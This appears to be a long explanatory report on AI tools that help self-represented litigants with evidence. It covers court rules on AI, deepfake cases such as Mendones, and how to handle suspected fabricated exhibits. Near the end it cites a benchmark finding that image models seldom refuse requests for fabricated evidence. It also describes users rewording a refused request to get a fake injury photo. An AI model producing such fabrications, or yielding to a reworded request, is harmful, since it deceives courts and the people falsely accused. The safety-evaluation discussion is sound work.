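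In an Australian insolvency case, lawyers reviewed and corrected AI summaries by hand but still missed errors. The companies that brought the case had used AI to summarise more than 7,500 documents, and the other side found the errors through spot checks. *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the judge moved the hearing from September 2026 to February 2027 and ordered the companies to pay the costs this wasted. But she mainly blamed the companies' late disclosure of how large the exercise had become. She saw nothing wrong with using AI for a mechanical task if people check the results against the documents, and suggested that the other side use it too.

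A tool that summarises a parent's messages should link every line of the summary to the original message. The parent should open the original for every line they plan to use and read the messages before and after it, because spot checks can miss errors. If 10 lines out of 200 are wrong, a check of 20 random lines has about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them. The judge should get the messages themselves, with the summary only as a guide.

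### Translation

Machine translation is good enough to help someone understand a court paper, but a small choice of wording can change the meaning of evidence. In Mexican Spanish, a landlord who writes "ahorita lo arreglo" may mean he will fix something right now or at some vague later time. Translating this as "I'll fix it right now" may make the promise firmer than he intended. Spanish also often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so it may be unclear who made a threat, and the translation may name the wrong person.

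A user who submits machine-translated evidence should file the original with it and ask a qualified translator to check the important passages. In English civil courts, a witness statement in another language needs a translation that the translator certifies as accurate. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, asked in its consultation paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) whether to allow public translation tools if the party names the tool, so that the other side can use it to check the translation. The council doesn't want to discourage people without lawyers from using machine translation. But the same tool may repeat its mistake, so a second tool would be a better check, and a bilingual person would be better still.

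Nobody should sign a declaration in a language they can't read. It is safer to write it in their own language and file it with a translation, if the court allows this.

### Transcripts of recordings

Automatic transcription is prone to several errors when the recording is of a quarrel. It can drop a short word such as "not", which turns "I did not touch her" into a confession. It may also mix up speakers when people shout over each other, and some systems invent words during silence or noise.

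The tool should link each line of the transcript to its time in the recording and mark unclear words as "[unclear]" instead of guessing. The user then needs to listen to the whole recording while reading the transcript, and should correct speaker labels only where they recognise the voice. They should give the court the recording as well as the transcript, and ask the clerk in advance whether the court requires a certified transcript and how to play the audio.

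### "Enhanced" photos

Brightening a whole photo makes existing detail easier to see, but AI sharpening adds detail that is typical of similar pictures. The result may be more convincing than the original but less accurate. For example, sharpening can give a blurred number plate clear but wrong digits, or make a faint mark on an arm look like a bruise.

A tool that helps with evidence shouldn't offer AI enhancement. If a photo of mould, for example, is too dark, the user can brighten a copy, label it as brightened and file it with the original. If the mould is still there, a new photo in daylight is better than either. The user should disclose any AI filter they have already applied.

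### Court rules on AI in sworn evidence

New South Wales has some of the strictest rules. The Supreme Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bans using generative AI to write the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. AI may still help with work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. The court reasons that these documents should reflect a person's own knowledge. According to the Civil Justice Council, an affidavit must also state that nobody used AI to generate its content.

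The restrictions have spread since they took effect in February 2025. The Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* applies them from 12 January 2026 to all proceedings in that court, which hears most of the state's applications for protective orders. Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025) reports that the Chief Justice announced a review in November 2025, but the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* still listed the Supreme Court's note in May 2026.

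Australia's federal family court is more permissive. According to *FCFCOA practice direction on AI use lists obligations for all court users* (Carolino, 2026), users must check anything AI has written, must not alter or generate material in a misleading way, and must keep sensitive information out of public AI tools. If the court asks, they must also explain which tool they used and how they reviewed the output. A mother in Sydney who asks the Local Court for a protective order and the family court for a parenting order therefore has to follow two sets of rules on AI while describing the same events. A tool should ask which court a document is for before it offers to reword a sentence.

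England's rules already require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable, and they may soon change. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council proposed that lawyers who prepare trial witness statements should declare that AI had not generated or rephrased the content. Spelling, grammar and transcription tools were exempt. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that under the council's final report, published in October, witnesses themselves would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. The report focuses on how AI affected the evidence rather than on which tool the witness used.

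"Influenced" is a broad word. If a tool asks the tenant how her landlord found out about the heating, and she then remembers a phone call, the tool has influenced her statement even though the memory is her own. The committee writing the rules will need to specify whether this counts.

The report is only a recommendation so far. It covers civil courts, which hear eviction cases, but not family courts. It also doesn't address how people without lawyers may use AI, and recommends that the council and the rule committee consider that question urgently.

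Family judges are already dealing with problems in evidence prepared with AI. *AI in the family courts* (julia507) relays a report of a case in which lawyers questioned a witness at length about how AI had helped with a statement, and the judge still wasn't clear about it afterwards. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes a case in which an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce parenting assessments. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the assessments considerable weight.

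The American examples in the council's consultation paper deal more with disclosure and citations than with witnesses' own words. One federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires anyone who uses generative AI for a court paper, including people without lawyers, to identify the tool and the parts it wrote. His order covers only the federal cases assigned to him. State family and housing courts may have different rules or none, so a tool has to check the rules of the user's own court.

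### People who write poorly or in a second language

Limits on AI do the most harm to people who struggle to write and can't pay someone to help. A lawyer can turn a client's rambling account into a clear statement, and even the detailed rules for England's business courts let the lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting" it, as long as the content comes from the witness. A cleaner with little English who asks ChatGPT for the same help may be breaking the rules in New South Wales. In Lou and Shin's mock court, retired judges rated lay people's claims lower than lawyers', so someone with a good case can lose it because of poor writing.

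Doughty Street Chambers mentions a similar argument, that AI could help the court by helping people with learning difficulties or little education express themselves. The judge in the burial case may have left room for this, since he objected to ChatGPT partly because the witnesses were "sophisticated people" who had no good reason to use it.

Supporters of the limits reply that a lawyer has professional duties and can ask the client what they meant, while a model may guess. They also argue that honest people who write their own statements could lose to opponents whose AI-written statements are more persuasive. Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* points out that controlling partners can also use a polished statement to make their allegations look respectable. These are real dangers, but the last two also arise when only one side can afford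 a lawyer.

A ban is also hard to enforce. Doughty Street Chambers doubts that people or software can reliably tell whether AI helped write a document, and worries that this question would cause side disputes. The ban would depend on users to follow it and admit what they had done, so dishonest users could ignore it.

A fairer rule would allow help with wording if the user keeps the first account and every later version, so that the judge can see what changed. Victoria takes a more open approach than New South Wales. Australasian Lawyer's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* reports that Victoria's Supreme Court allows AI tools and acknowledges that they may improve access to justice.

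Where a court bans rewording, a tool can still explain the form, ask open questions, sort the answers and help the user find a human interpreter or a legal aid clinic. If the court accepts transcription, the cleaner could dictate her account in her own language and correct the transcript herself. Her declaration might have clumsy sentences, but a judge can ask her about them at the hearing.

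## What should a tool do when its own user may be fabricating evidence?

A tool should refuse to make anything that a judge could mistake for a record of a real event, and then help the user prove the same point honestly. Some people who ask for a fake are lying. Others want to prove something that did happen, such as a threat their former partner has since deleted, and don't realise that a made-up screenshot of a real message is still false evidence. The tool usually can't tell who is lying, so it should ask questions before drawing conclusions.

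### The Mendones case

Ariel and Maridol Mendones represented themselves in a housing case against the property company Cushman & Wakefield in Alameda County, California. They wanted $8.7 million, according to the Frank on Fraud blog post *Deepfake Fraud Testimony Caught In Court By Judge*. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the two sides have no genuine dispute about the important facts. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had made or altered nine of their exhibits.

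Berman, who writes for EDRM, a group that works on electronic evidence, quotes the judge's order at length.

| Exhibits | What they were supposed to be | What gave them away | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A and 6C | Video testimony from a witness, Geri Haas | A robotic voice, a looping picture, lips out of time with the words, and little resemblance to a real video of Haas | Deepfakes |
| 7 | Photos from a doorbell camera | A man in colour against a black-and-white background | Materially altered |
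| 35 and 40 | An Instagram chat and a Zoom group chat | The same menu bar in both, and odd fonts and spacing in exhibit 40 | Made by AI or materially altered |
| 3, 6B, 21 and 27 | Other evidence for the same request | The judge stayed suspicious but lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate | None |

Frank on Fraud counts all nine as fakes, but the judge reached a finding on only five.

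At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses were dead or that she couldn't contact them. In July the judge ordered both plaintiffs to answer questions under oath about how they had obtained the exhibits. Maridol Mendones replied that the videos in exhibits 6A to 6D all involved AI, and that Haas had given her the one in 6A.

The judge didn't believe her, reasoning that the metadata in exhibit 6A listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, while Apple's own AI features need iOS 18 and a much newer phone. The judge's reasoning has a gap, because anyone can make a deepfake with a website or another company's app. Still, metadata describing an ordinary camera recording doesn't fit an AI-made video, whatever software produced it. The judge also suspected that someone had added some of the metadata later.

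DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs broke section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which requires factual claims to have evidence behind them, by presenting fabricated evidence. On 9 September 2025 the judge imposed a terminating sanction, a penalty that ends a party's case, and dismissed the lawsuit permanently. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had contested her provisional ruling but didn't come to the hearing.

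She considered three lesser or different penalties:

- A fine was too light, because deepfakes do more damage to courts than invented citations.
- Excluding the fake exhibits would be "effectively toothless", because other fakes might get past the court or the other side.
- Referring the plaintiffs for prosecution would be "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial".

Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes her view that dismissal was proportional to the harm and would show the court's "zero tolerance" for deepfakes.

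The plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that she hadn't proved the video came from AI. That argument was hard to reconcile with Maridol Mendones' own sworn answer about AI. Landymore reports in *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked* that the judge refused on 6 November. (The headline is wrong, since no lawyer was involved on the plaintiffs' side.)

One trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and another judge might have excluded the fakes and let the rest of the case continue. But these plaintiffs also lost the chance to use at least one apparently genuine video of Haas. A tenant defending an eviction could lose her home if a judge struck out her answer for submitting fake evidence.

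*AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* (Heaton, Cleary and Navin, February 2026) calls the Mendones video "incredibly primitive" by current standards. Heaton works for CivAI, a group that demonstrates the dangers of AI, and Cleary and Navin work for the National Center for State Courts. They think the video was caught only because the technology was obsolete; nobody knows how many better fakes have gone unnoticed.

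### A photograph of an attacker

In October 2025, a woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, told police that a stranger had forced his way into her home, and showed them a picture of him. Officers found no sign of a crime. She called again and said the man had also sexually battered her. Fox 13's *St. Pete police say woman faked crime using AI-generated image* reports that a detective recognised the picture from a TikTok prank, in which people use AI to add a strange man to a photo of their home and send it to relatives.

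In *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story*, Marcus describes a woman who made a picture with ChatGPT days before the attack she reported. Police found the picture in a deleted folder. She told them she was depressed and seeking attention. She later pleaded no contest to making a false report, and received probation and a fine.

This was a criminal case, and the woman hadn't asked for a protective order, but it shows why an image generator can't identify fabricated evidence from the request alone. Adding a man to a picture of a sofa is a harmless joke in most conversations. But people use a court-help tool to prepare for court, so it can treat any request for a realistic picture of an event as a request for evidence.

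### What lawyers must do

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which forbid lawyers to fabricate evidence, help a witness lie or offer evidence they know is false. In a civil case, a lawyer may also refuse to offer evidence that they reasonably believe is false.

A lawyer who learns that important evidence they have already offered is false must try to correct it, usually by first urging the client in private to cooperate. If that fails and nothing else will undo the harm, the lawyer must tell the court, even if this means revealing confidential information. These duties apply only when the lawyer actually knows the evidence is false. A lawyer should resolve doubts in the client's favour but can't ignore an obvious lie.

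Louisiana has gone further with Act 250, which requires lawyers to take reasonable care to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it (Practice Source, *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*). The act wouldn't have applied to the Mendones plaintiffs, who had no lawyer.

The ban on helping to fabricate evidence carries over fully to a tool. A tool doesn't have to investigate whether a picture of a bruise is a real photograph if it generated the picture itself. Talking to the user privately and giving them the benefit of the doubt also carry over.

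A lawyer's duty to check evidence applies only partly to a tool. A lawyer can call a neighbour, examine a phone and notice when a client's story changes, but a tool has only what the user types or uploads. It can still ask where a file came from and point out dates that conflict.

A lawyer's duty to tell the court about false evidence shouldn't extend to an AI tool. That duty applies to a licensed person who knows the evidence is false and can lose their licence for misconduct. A chatbot lacks that knowledge and isn't a licensed professional. It should instead remind users, before they sign, that they are responsible for their own papers, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out for people in New York who use AI without a lawyer.

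### Where to draw the line

One way to judge a request is to imagine the finished item with a completely honest label. A screenshot labelled "cropped to hide my account number" is as useful as an unlabelled one. But a picture labelled "bruise, made by AI from my description" is useless as a photograph, so anyone who plans to file it as one is relying on the judge not knowing how they made it.

The five requests below are ordered from usually innocent to usually fraudulent. For each one, the answer to one question can change what the tool should do.

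### Cropping a screenshot

A tenant asks the tool to cut down a screenshot of her texts with the landlord. The tool should first ask, "What do you want to leave out?" If it is a bank account number or empty space, the tool can reply:

> I can crop a copy to hide your account number. I suggest keeping the full screenshot, because the judge or your landlord may ask to see it. I'll label the copy "cropped to hide account number".

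If a tenant wants to remove her own message saying "I'll pay you on Friday", the tool should decline and explain that the landlord probably has the same message. She can instead file the whole conversation and highlight the lines that matter on a copy.

### Brightening a photograph

The question for a dark photo of an injury is "Do you want to lighten the whole picture or change one part of it?" A safe reply would be:

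> I can lighten a copy of the whole photo a little. I won't darken the mark, because then the photo would show something the camera didn't record. You can file the original with the lighter copy.

Even an edit to the whole photo can mislead. Stronger colours can make a faint yellow mark look purple, so the tool should adjust only brightness, and only slightly. Matthewman's *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* names both fabricated and "improperly enhanced" evidence as things courts have to watch for. If the photo is still unclear, the user can testify about what the mark looked like and ask for records from any doctor who saw it.

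### Recreating a deleted message

A woman seeking a protective order writes to an AI tool, "He deleted the text where he threatened me. I remember exactly what it said. Can you make a screenshot of it?" She may be telling the truth, but the screenshot would present her memory as the original message. If her former partner shows that it is fake, the judge may stop trusting her.

The tool should ask, "Could there be a copy anywhere?" The message may still be on an old phone, a linked tablet or a backup, or she may have forwarded it to a friend. If there is no copy, the tool can reply:

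> I can't make a screenshot, because the court would take it for the real message. You can still tell the judge about the message. In your declaration, you can say when he sent it, what you remember of the words, and why you no longer have it. If you aren't sure of the exact words, you should say so.

Courts generally prefer the original when a party wants to prove what a message said. If the message no longer exists, they usually allow testimony about it, unless the party offering the testimony destroyed it in bad faith. A user who no longer has the message can also tell the judge who else saw it and what she did after reading it, such as calling her sister or changing the locks.

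Other missing records are often easier to replace. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) warns that image models can now produce plausible receipts, notices and screenshots, and suggests checking them against the issuer's records. A tenant who has lost proof of a rent payment can get a statement from her bank instead of recreating the receipt.

False messages can do serious harm in these cases. Heaton and colleagues mention a woman in Florida who spent two days in jail for violating a protective order after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate texts from her.

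### Writing a statement for someone who hasn't spoken

A father writes, "My neighbour saw her hit my son. Write a statement and I'll get him to sign it." The tool should ask, "Has your neighbour told you what he saw, and is he willing to say it in court?"

Lawyers do draft statements for witnesses, but only after asking them what they know. Here the tool would be writing the neighbour's memories from the father's account. The neighbour might sign out of friendship without reading closely, and could then face questions under oath about things he never saw. A better reply would be:

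> I can't write what your neighbour saw, because only he knows that. I can give you a page of questions for him to answer in his own words, such as where he was and what he saw and heard. He will probably need to come to the hearing as well.

The questions must not contain the father's version of events. If the neighbour says he heard shouting but saw nothing, the statement has to say that. If the neighbour doesn't want to come to court, the father can ask the clerk about a subpoena, a court paper that orders a witness to attend. If the neighbour witnessed nothing, the father can only testify to what he knows himself.

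### Making an image of an injury

The last request is "Make a photo of my arm with a bruise on it, like the one he gave me." The tool should refuse whatever the user's reason, since no honest use of the picture in court would require it to look like a photograph. But it should still ask, "Did anyone see the injury, or did you get treatment for it?" A good reply would be:

> I'm sorry this happened. I can't make a picture of the injury, because the court could take it for a real photo, and that could badly damage your case. You can tell the judge about the injury without a photo by describing where the bruise was, how big it was and how long it lasted. If a doctor, friend or co-worker saw it, I can help you list what to ask them for.

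She can also mark the place of the injury on a simple outline of a body, label it as drawn from memory, and ask the judge for permission to use it. Nobody would mistake the drawing for a record of the injury, as they might with an AI photograph.

If the user replies that there was no bruise but that the judge won't believe her without one, the tool should tell her more bluntly that she could lose the case and face a criminal charge if she files the picture. It should also help her describe only what did happen. A judge can grant a protective order for threats or other conduct that left no mark.

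### Do current models refuse?

The best available evidence suggests that image generators hardly ever refuse harmful requests. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 669 harmful requests to 11 current models. One of the five types of request was for fabricated evidence, credentials and records. At least four of five human reviewers had to approve each request, and one of their criteria was that it had a clear harmful purpose.

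The models refused an average of 2.45% of the requests, or about 16 out of 669. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, and Wan 2.7 Image the fewest, at 0.45%. These figures cover all five types of harm, so the rate for fabricated evidence alone could be higher or lower.

AI judges scored each image from 1 to 5 for how well it would serve its harmful purpose, and their scores closely matched human ratings on a sample. Fabricated evidence averaged 3.57, the lowest of the five types. But when people compared images with text versions of the same content, fabricated evidence was one of the two types where the image added most, which is a good reason to be especially strict about images.

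For its article with the National Center for State Courts, CivAI used popular consumer AI models to recreate one of the Mendones videos and the fake group message. Both came out more plausible than the originals, though CivAI based the new video on the deepfake rather than on Haas's real face. These two examples show that a litigant wouldn't need special software or skills, although they can't show how often models refuse.

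A provider could also check each picture before the user receives it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones. Existing safety filters that looked only at the image caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. A new method, which used GPT-5.4 to check set conditions for each type of harm, caught 90.8% and wrongly flagged none of the harmless images. This is promising, but with only 200 harmless images tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a service that makes a million harmless pictures would wrongly block 15,000 of them.

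No comparable test seems to have been published for written requests, such as writing a statement for a witness who hasn't given an account. A provider could start by testing an honest and a dishonest version of each of the five requests above. The tool should have to pass with both versions, because a tool that refuses an honest request, such as cropping out an account number, isn't safe either.

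A court-help tool can avoid much of the problem by not generating images at all. Its users can still open another app, though, so the tool needs to explain why it refuses and offer an honest alternative.

### Refusing, warning and reporting

Refusing to fabricate evidence does very little harm to an honest user if the tool then helps her with the evidence she has, but accusing her of lying can do much more. A woman who has finally described years of abuse may give up on the protective order if a chatbot treats her as a suspect.

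Suspicion is also an unreliable sign that an uploaded file is fake. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found in *Can You Trust What You See?* that AI models missed most of the fake photographs from the best image generators, and that ordinary people did no better than chance on them. Conflicting details often have innocent explanations. For example, an app may have removed a photo's date, or a frightened person may have mixed up the order of events.

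A tool shouldn't report its users to the court or the other side. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 users upload a fake, and a tool flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of honest users. Of the 59 people flagged, about 50 would be honest. Better software would improve these numbers, but people would still stop confiding in a tool that might report them, and it would have fewer chances to talk anyone out of filing a fake.

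The opposite argument is that the other side needs protection too. A father who loses contact with his children because of a fake recording has a strong complaint against any tool that detected signs of the fraud and did not disclose them. But the judge and the other side can question the person who offers the evidence, while the tool can only guess whether it is genuine. The tool can best protect the father by keeping the fake out of the papers it helps prepare.

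When the date on a picture doesn't match the user's account, the tool can point out the mismatch instead of judging her. For example, it could write, "This file's date is two weeks after the day you described. Do you know why?" If she says she sent it to herself later, the tool can help her find the original. If she can't explain the date, it should advise her not to submit the picture until she can.

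Before anyone files a photo, recording or screenshot, the tool can also ask whether the user or anyone else used AI on it, whether anyone has edited it, and which app or device it came from. Judge Kolakowski asked similar questions in *Mendones*. Asking every user avoids singling anyone out, and may catch a fake that a user received from someone else and believed. If the user says the picture is AI-made, the tool should leave it out and remove any sentence that relies on it.

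Some users will rephrase a refused request, for example by asking for a picture of a bruise "for a first-aid poster" after asking for one to use in court. The tool should keep refusing such pictures for the rest of that case, since the second picture could be used as false evidence just as easily as the first.

### How to withdraw a false exhibit

If the user hasn't filed the exhibit yet, they can take it out and correct every paragraph that mentions it. They should keep the file itself, because deleting it could look like destroying evidence.

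If the user has already filed a false exhibit, they should talk to a lawyer before correcting it if at all possible, because admitting that the exhibit is false can also mean admitting to a crime. They should also act quickly, because some states, including Florida and New York, give people a defence to perjury if they take back a false statement in the same case early enough, generally before it has affected the case or it has become obvious that the falsehood will be exposed. The tool should explain this and give the number of the public defender or legal aid office before it offers to draft anything.

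A notice of withdrawal can be short:

> I withdraw Exhibit C, which I filed on 4 May. It is not a real screenshot. I also withdraw paragraph 7 of my declaration, which relies on it. I ask the court not to consider either of them.

The user files the notice with the clerk and sends a copy to the other side. If a hearing is only a day or two away, the user should also tell the judge when it starts. The lawyer can advise whether to explain how the exhibit came about, but any explanation has to be true. If the judge has already made an order that relied on the exhibit, such as a temporary protective order, the notice should mention the order so the judge can reconsider it.

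In California, someone who wants the court to punish their opponent under section 128.7 must send the opponent the motion at least 21 days before filing it. An opponent who withdraws the false paper within that time normally avoids a penalty under that section. A tool that finds such a motion among a user's papers should tell the user the date the 21 days end.

The Mendones plaintiffs had about two months between the judge's order to explain and the final hearing, and they spent that time defending the exhibits. Withdrawing them early might not have saved the case, since judges treat invented evidence more harshly than invented citations, but it would have given the judge a reason to consider a lesser penalty. A user who withdraws false exhibits can also still ask the court to consider any real evidence they have.

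## What should a tool do when the other side's evidence may be fake?

Melissa Sims, a nurse in Florida, went to jail over text messages she says she never sent. A tool can show someone in her position how to deny under oath that they sent the messages, which records might support them and how to ask for the originals. It shouldn't declare the messages fake, because it can't reliably tell, and a mistake could hurt either side.

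### Arrests over screenshots

In November 2024 Sims called the police during a dispute with her boyfriend, who told them that she had punched, scratched and kicked him. They arrested her for battery, and a judge released her on bond on the condition that she stay away from him. He later accused her of sending him insulting texts, and police arrested her again.

Accounts differ on how long she was in jail. Orlando television station WFTV reports 24 hours, while Pradelli and Mettendorf (2026), in *No one verified the evidence*, report two days. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379* quotes a local newspaper that counted two nights after two arrests, so the 24 hours may cover only one arrest. Heaton and colleagues wrote that she had allegedly violated a protective order, but the fuller reports describe a no-contact condition in her criminal case.

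Prosecutors dropped the charge against Sims over the texts after eight months, and in December 2025 a jury acquitted her of battery. Sims says her phone company's records proved that the texts weren't real. *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, by LaGrone, reports that her former boyfriend denies making them. The use of AI remains an allegation, and the database lists the technology as unknown. The acquittal doesn't settle where the texts came from, because the jury was deciding the battery charge.

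People faked messages long before AI made it easy. In California, a drug counsellor told sheriff's deputies that a former patient, Shawn Stewart, kept breaking a restraining order, and gave them emails and texts as proof. According to Longreads, the deputies arrested him based only on screenshots, without checking whether the emails were genuine. *Defendant Sentenced to Prison for Stalking, False Imprisonment of Former Patient* (Sacramento County District Attorney's Office, 2024) appears to describe the same case. The counsellor had sent the threatening emails to herself and doctored them to implicate him. She received more than nine years in prison for crimes that included stalking and perjury.

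Two other criminal cases are similar. A Maryland man altered evidence and got his former girlfriend jailed twice. The federal judge who sentenced him said he had succeeded in "weaponising the criminal justice system" against her (Jamaica Observer, 2020, *Cyberstalker gets 4 years in prison for war on woman*). In November 2026, a man in Tucson, Arizona, won release from prison in a stalking case after new evidence emerged about who may have written the harassing emails used against him (Seely, 2026, *Tucson YouTuber ordered freed from prison after new email evidence*). Two weeks earlier, *Emails reportedly from prosecutor’s home rock Tucson stalking case* (Seely and Steller, 2026) had reported that some of the emails came from the alleged victim's home.

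There is less evidence from civil courts. Matthewman, a federal judge in Florida, quotes the court consultant Michael Navin, who says lawyers are reporting more doctored pictures, texts and audio in divorce and custody cases. Navin mentions one judge who penalised a party for submitting a fake recording in a custody dispute. Matthewman isn't aware of a flood of such cases so far, though any count would miss fakes that went undetected.

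Fakes may also turn up in appeals. Schmitz (2026), in *Counsel should check that trial transcripts filed on appeal aren’t AI-created fakes*, reports a senior Canadian family lawyer's advice to read supposedly certified transcripts closely and early. Appeal judges generally rely on the transcript to learn what witnesses said, so one altered answer could affect the result. A parent without a lawyer can compare the transcript with their own notes and ask the trial court how to get an official copy or the audio.

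### Why first hearings are exposed

At an ex parte hearing, the other side isn't there to deny sending the messages. The judge may have a sworn petition, a few screenshots and several minutes to decide. Even a careful judge can question only the person who brought the screenshots.

Judges have said publicly that they worry about missing fakes, although they were talking about courts in general. Anna Blackburne-Rigsby, chief judge of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, described a litigant who fears that the other side has altered its evidence and wonders, "does the judge know?" Heaton and colleagues also quote Erica Yew, a California judge, who imagines someone filing a forged vehicle title with a county clerk, then getting a certified copy to use in court. Yew asked whether judges must now question "a source of evidence that has traditionally been reliable". A judge at an ex parte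 hearing often has much weaker evidence than a certified copy.

A fake can do even more damage once a no-contact order exists, because a single message may be enough for an arrest. Police may act on it before a judge hears from the accused. Sims and Stewart both went to jail this way. Herbert Dixon, a senior judge in Washington, D.C., told Pradelli and Mettendorf that police and prosecutors should check evidence more carefully before bringing charges.

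Many people in real danger have only screenshots, so a court that demanded forensic proof before granting a temporary order could leave them unprotected while they waited for an expert. A judge could instead ask the petitioner to open the conversation on their phone, which takes a minute and makes it harder to use a fake screenshot. Someone could still get around this by saving a second phone's number under the other person's name and texting themselves from it.

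If a temporary order is based on false evidence, the tool should first tell the person it restrains to obey it anyway. Texting "You faked those messages" to the petitioner would violate the order even if the accusation is true.

### Work out exactly what is wrong

Suppose a man receives a temporary protective order with three pages of screenshots attached. He tells a court-help tool, "These texts are fake. What do I do?" A safe reply would be:

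> I can't tell from a picture whether the texts are real, but if you didn't send them, you can tell the judge that. Until the hearing, you need to follow the order and not contact her, even about this. You should also keep your phone and not delete anything. Did you send any of these messages?

The last question matters because a misleading exhibit can mix real and false messages. If the man denies all of them and the petitioner then proves that he sent half, the judge may not believe him about the rest.

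The tool can then go through the exhibit with him one message at a time. For each message, he can record whether he sent it, whether the wording has changed and whether anything is missing before or after it. He can also note where he was at the time and who was with him. He should keep one copy of the exhibit clean and write his notes on a second copy.

The tool can point out details that the user may have missed. For example, a screenshot might show a message sent at 14:05 below a phone clock that reads 13:50. The screenshot may be forged, or the phone may have changed time zones. The tool should describe the mismatch and let the user ask about it.

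The user's statement should stick to what he knows. He can swear to "I did not send this message," but usually not to "She made this with AI." He doesn't need to argue that she used AI, and he would lose that argument if she showed that she didn't.

### Ask for the original

If the other side has filed only a copy, the user can ask for the original or look for an outside record.

| Exhibit | What to ask the other side for | Who else may have a record |
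|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of texts | The whole conversation on the phone, with the number visible | The phone company |
| Printed email | The email as a file, with its full header (routing data that email programs usually hide) | The email provider |
| Photo or video | The original file and the device that recorded it | Anyone else who was there |
| Voicemail or recording | The complete recording, not a clip | The phone company, for the time of the call |
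| Receipt or official letter | The original document | The bank, business or office that issued it |

The user should normally request evidence in writing and keep a copy of the request. Someone under a no-contact order must not send the request directly to the other side unless the order allows it. The tool should tell them to go through a lawyer or ask the clerk how to request evidence in their situation.

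Discovery is the formal process for getting evidence from an opponent before a hearing. Eviction and protective-order cases often move too quickly for it, and some courts limit it or require permission. If there isn't time, the user can ask the judge to have the other person bring the phone to the hearing.

Sims says phone-company records helped her, but they have limits. A customer can often download a log of their own texts that shows the numbers, dates and times but not the words. Messages sent through WhatsApp or between iPhones usually travel over the internet and may not appear in that log, so a missing entry means little until the user knows which app the messages supposedly came from. The user normally needs a subpoena to get someone else's records, and companies keep some records only briefly, so the user should ask early.

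The user should also save their own copy of the conversation. It may contain the original version of a text that the other side changed, or show that the two people were talking about something else that day. It won't prove that a message never existed, since the user could have deleted it.

### At the hearing

The user should object when the other side offers the exhibit, before the judge accepts it. A tool can help them prepare a short objection based on their notes:

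> I object to Exhibit 4. I did not send these messages. The pages show my name but no phone number, and my phone company's log has no texts to her that evening. I ask that she show the court the original conversation on her phone.

The judge may accept the exhibit anyway, because the standard for authentication is low. According to Gizmodo, if a man denies that a recorded voice is his, the other side usually needs only a witness who knows his voice and says it sounds like him under the federal rules. In a family case, that witness could be the person who made the fake.

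A court can accept an exhibit without believing it. The user can still testify that they didn't send the messages, show their own records and question the other side. Useful questions include "Which phone did you receive this on?", "Do you have it with you?" and "Who took the screenshot?" Runyon (2025) lists warning signs for judges that a litigant can also use: the evidence seems too good to be true, the original is missing, and the explanation for its absence is hard to believe. These signs don't prove forgery, since the original may be missing because someone lost their phone.

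If the user first sees the exhibit at the hearing, they can ask for more time. The tool should help them say what they would do with the time, such as "I need two weeks to get my phone records", and explain how a delay could hurt them. The judge may extend a temporary order until the new date, which could keep a parent away from home or from their children for longer. A tenant may have to keep paying rent to the court.

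The user can also ask for an expert to examine the original file or phone. In many courts the judge can appoint a neutral expert but may make the parties pay. Asking makes sense only if the exhibit could decide the case and cheaper checks haven't settled whether it is real. An expert may not be able to learn much from a printed screenshot alone.

### Why the tool shouldn't decide that an exhibit is fake

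Detection programs estimate whether AI made or altered a file. If most exhibits are real, false alarms are a problem, as they would be for a tool that reported its own users. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of exhibits are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 10% of the real ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 exhibits.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
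| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged exhibits, 45 (about 32%) are fake, so a tool that told every user with a flagged exhibit "This is fake" would be wrong about two times in three.

What a tool should do depends heavily on how common fakes are. With the same detector, about 8% of flagged exhibits would be fake if 1% of all exhibits were fake, and about 69% if 20% were. Nobody knows the real share in family or housing courts. It is probably higher among exhibits that users complain about, since some users know they never sent the message shown, but others complain because a genuine exhibit hurts their case.

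Real detectors may be much worse than the one in the illustration. In the 2026 study by Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, AI models missed most of the fake photographs from the best image generators. Rob D'Ovidio, who teaches AI forensics at Drexel University, made one AI photo for Pradelli and Mettendorf and ran it through three well-known detection programs. The estimated probability that it was AI-made ranged from 1% to 62%. A single photo can't establish an error rate, but the result shows that the answer a user gets could depend heavily on which program they choose.

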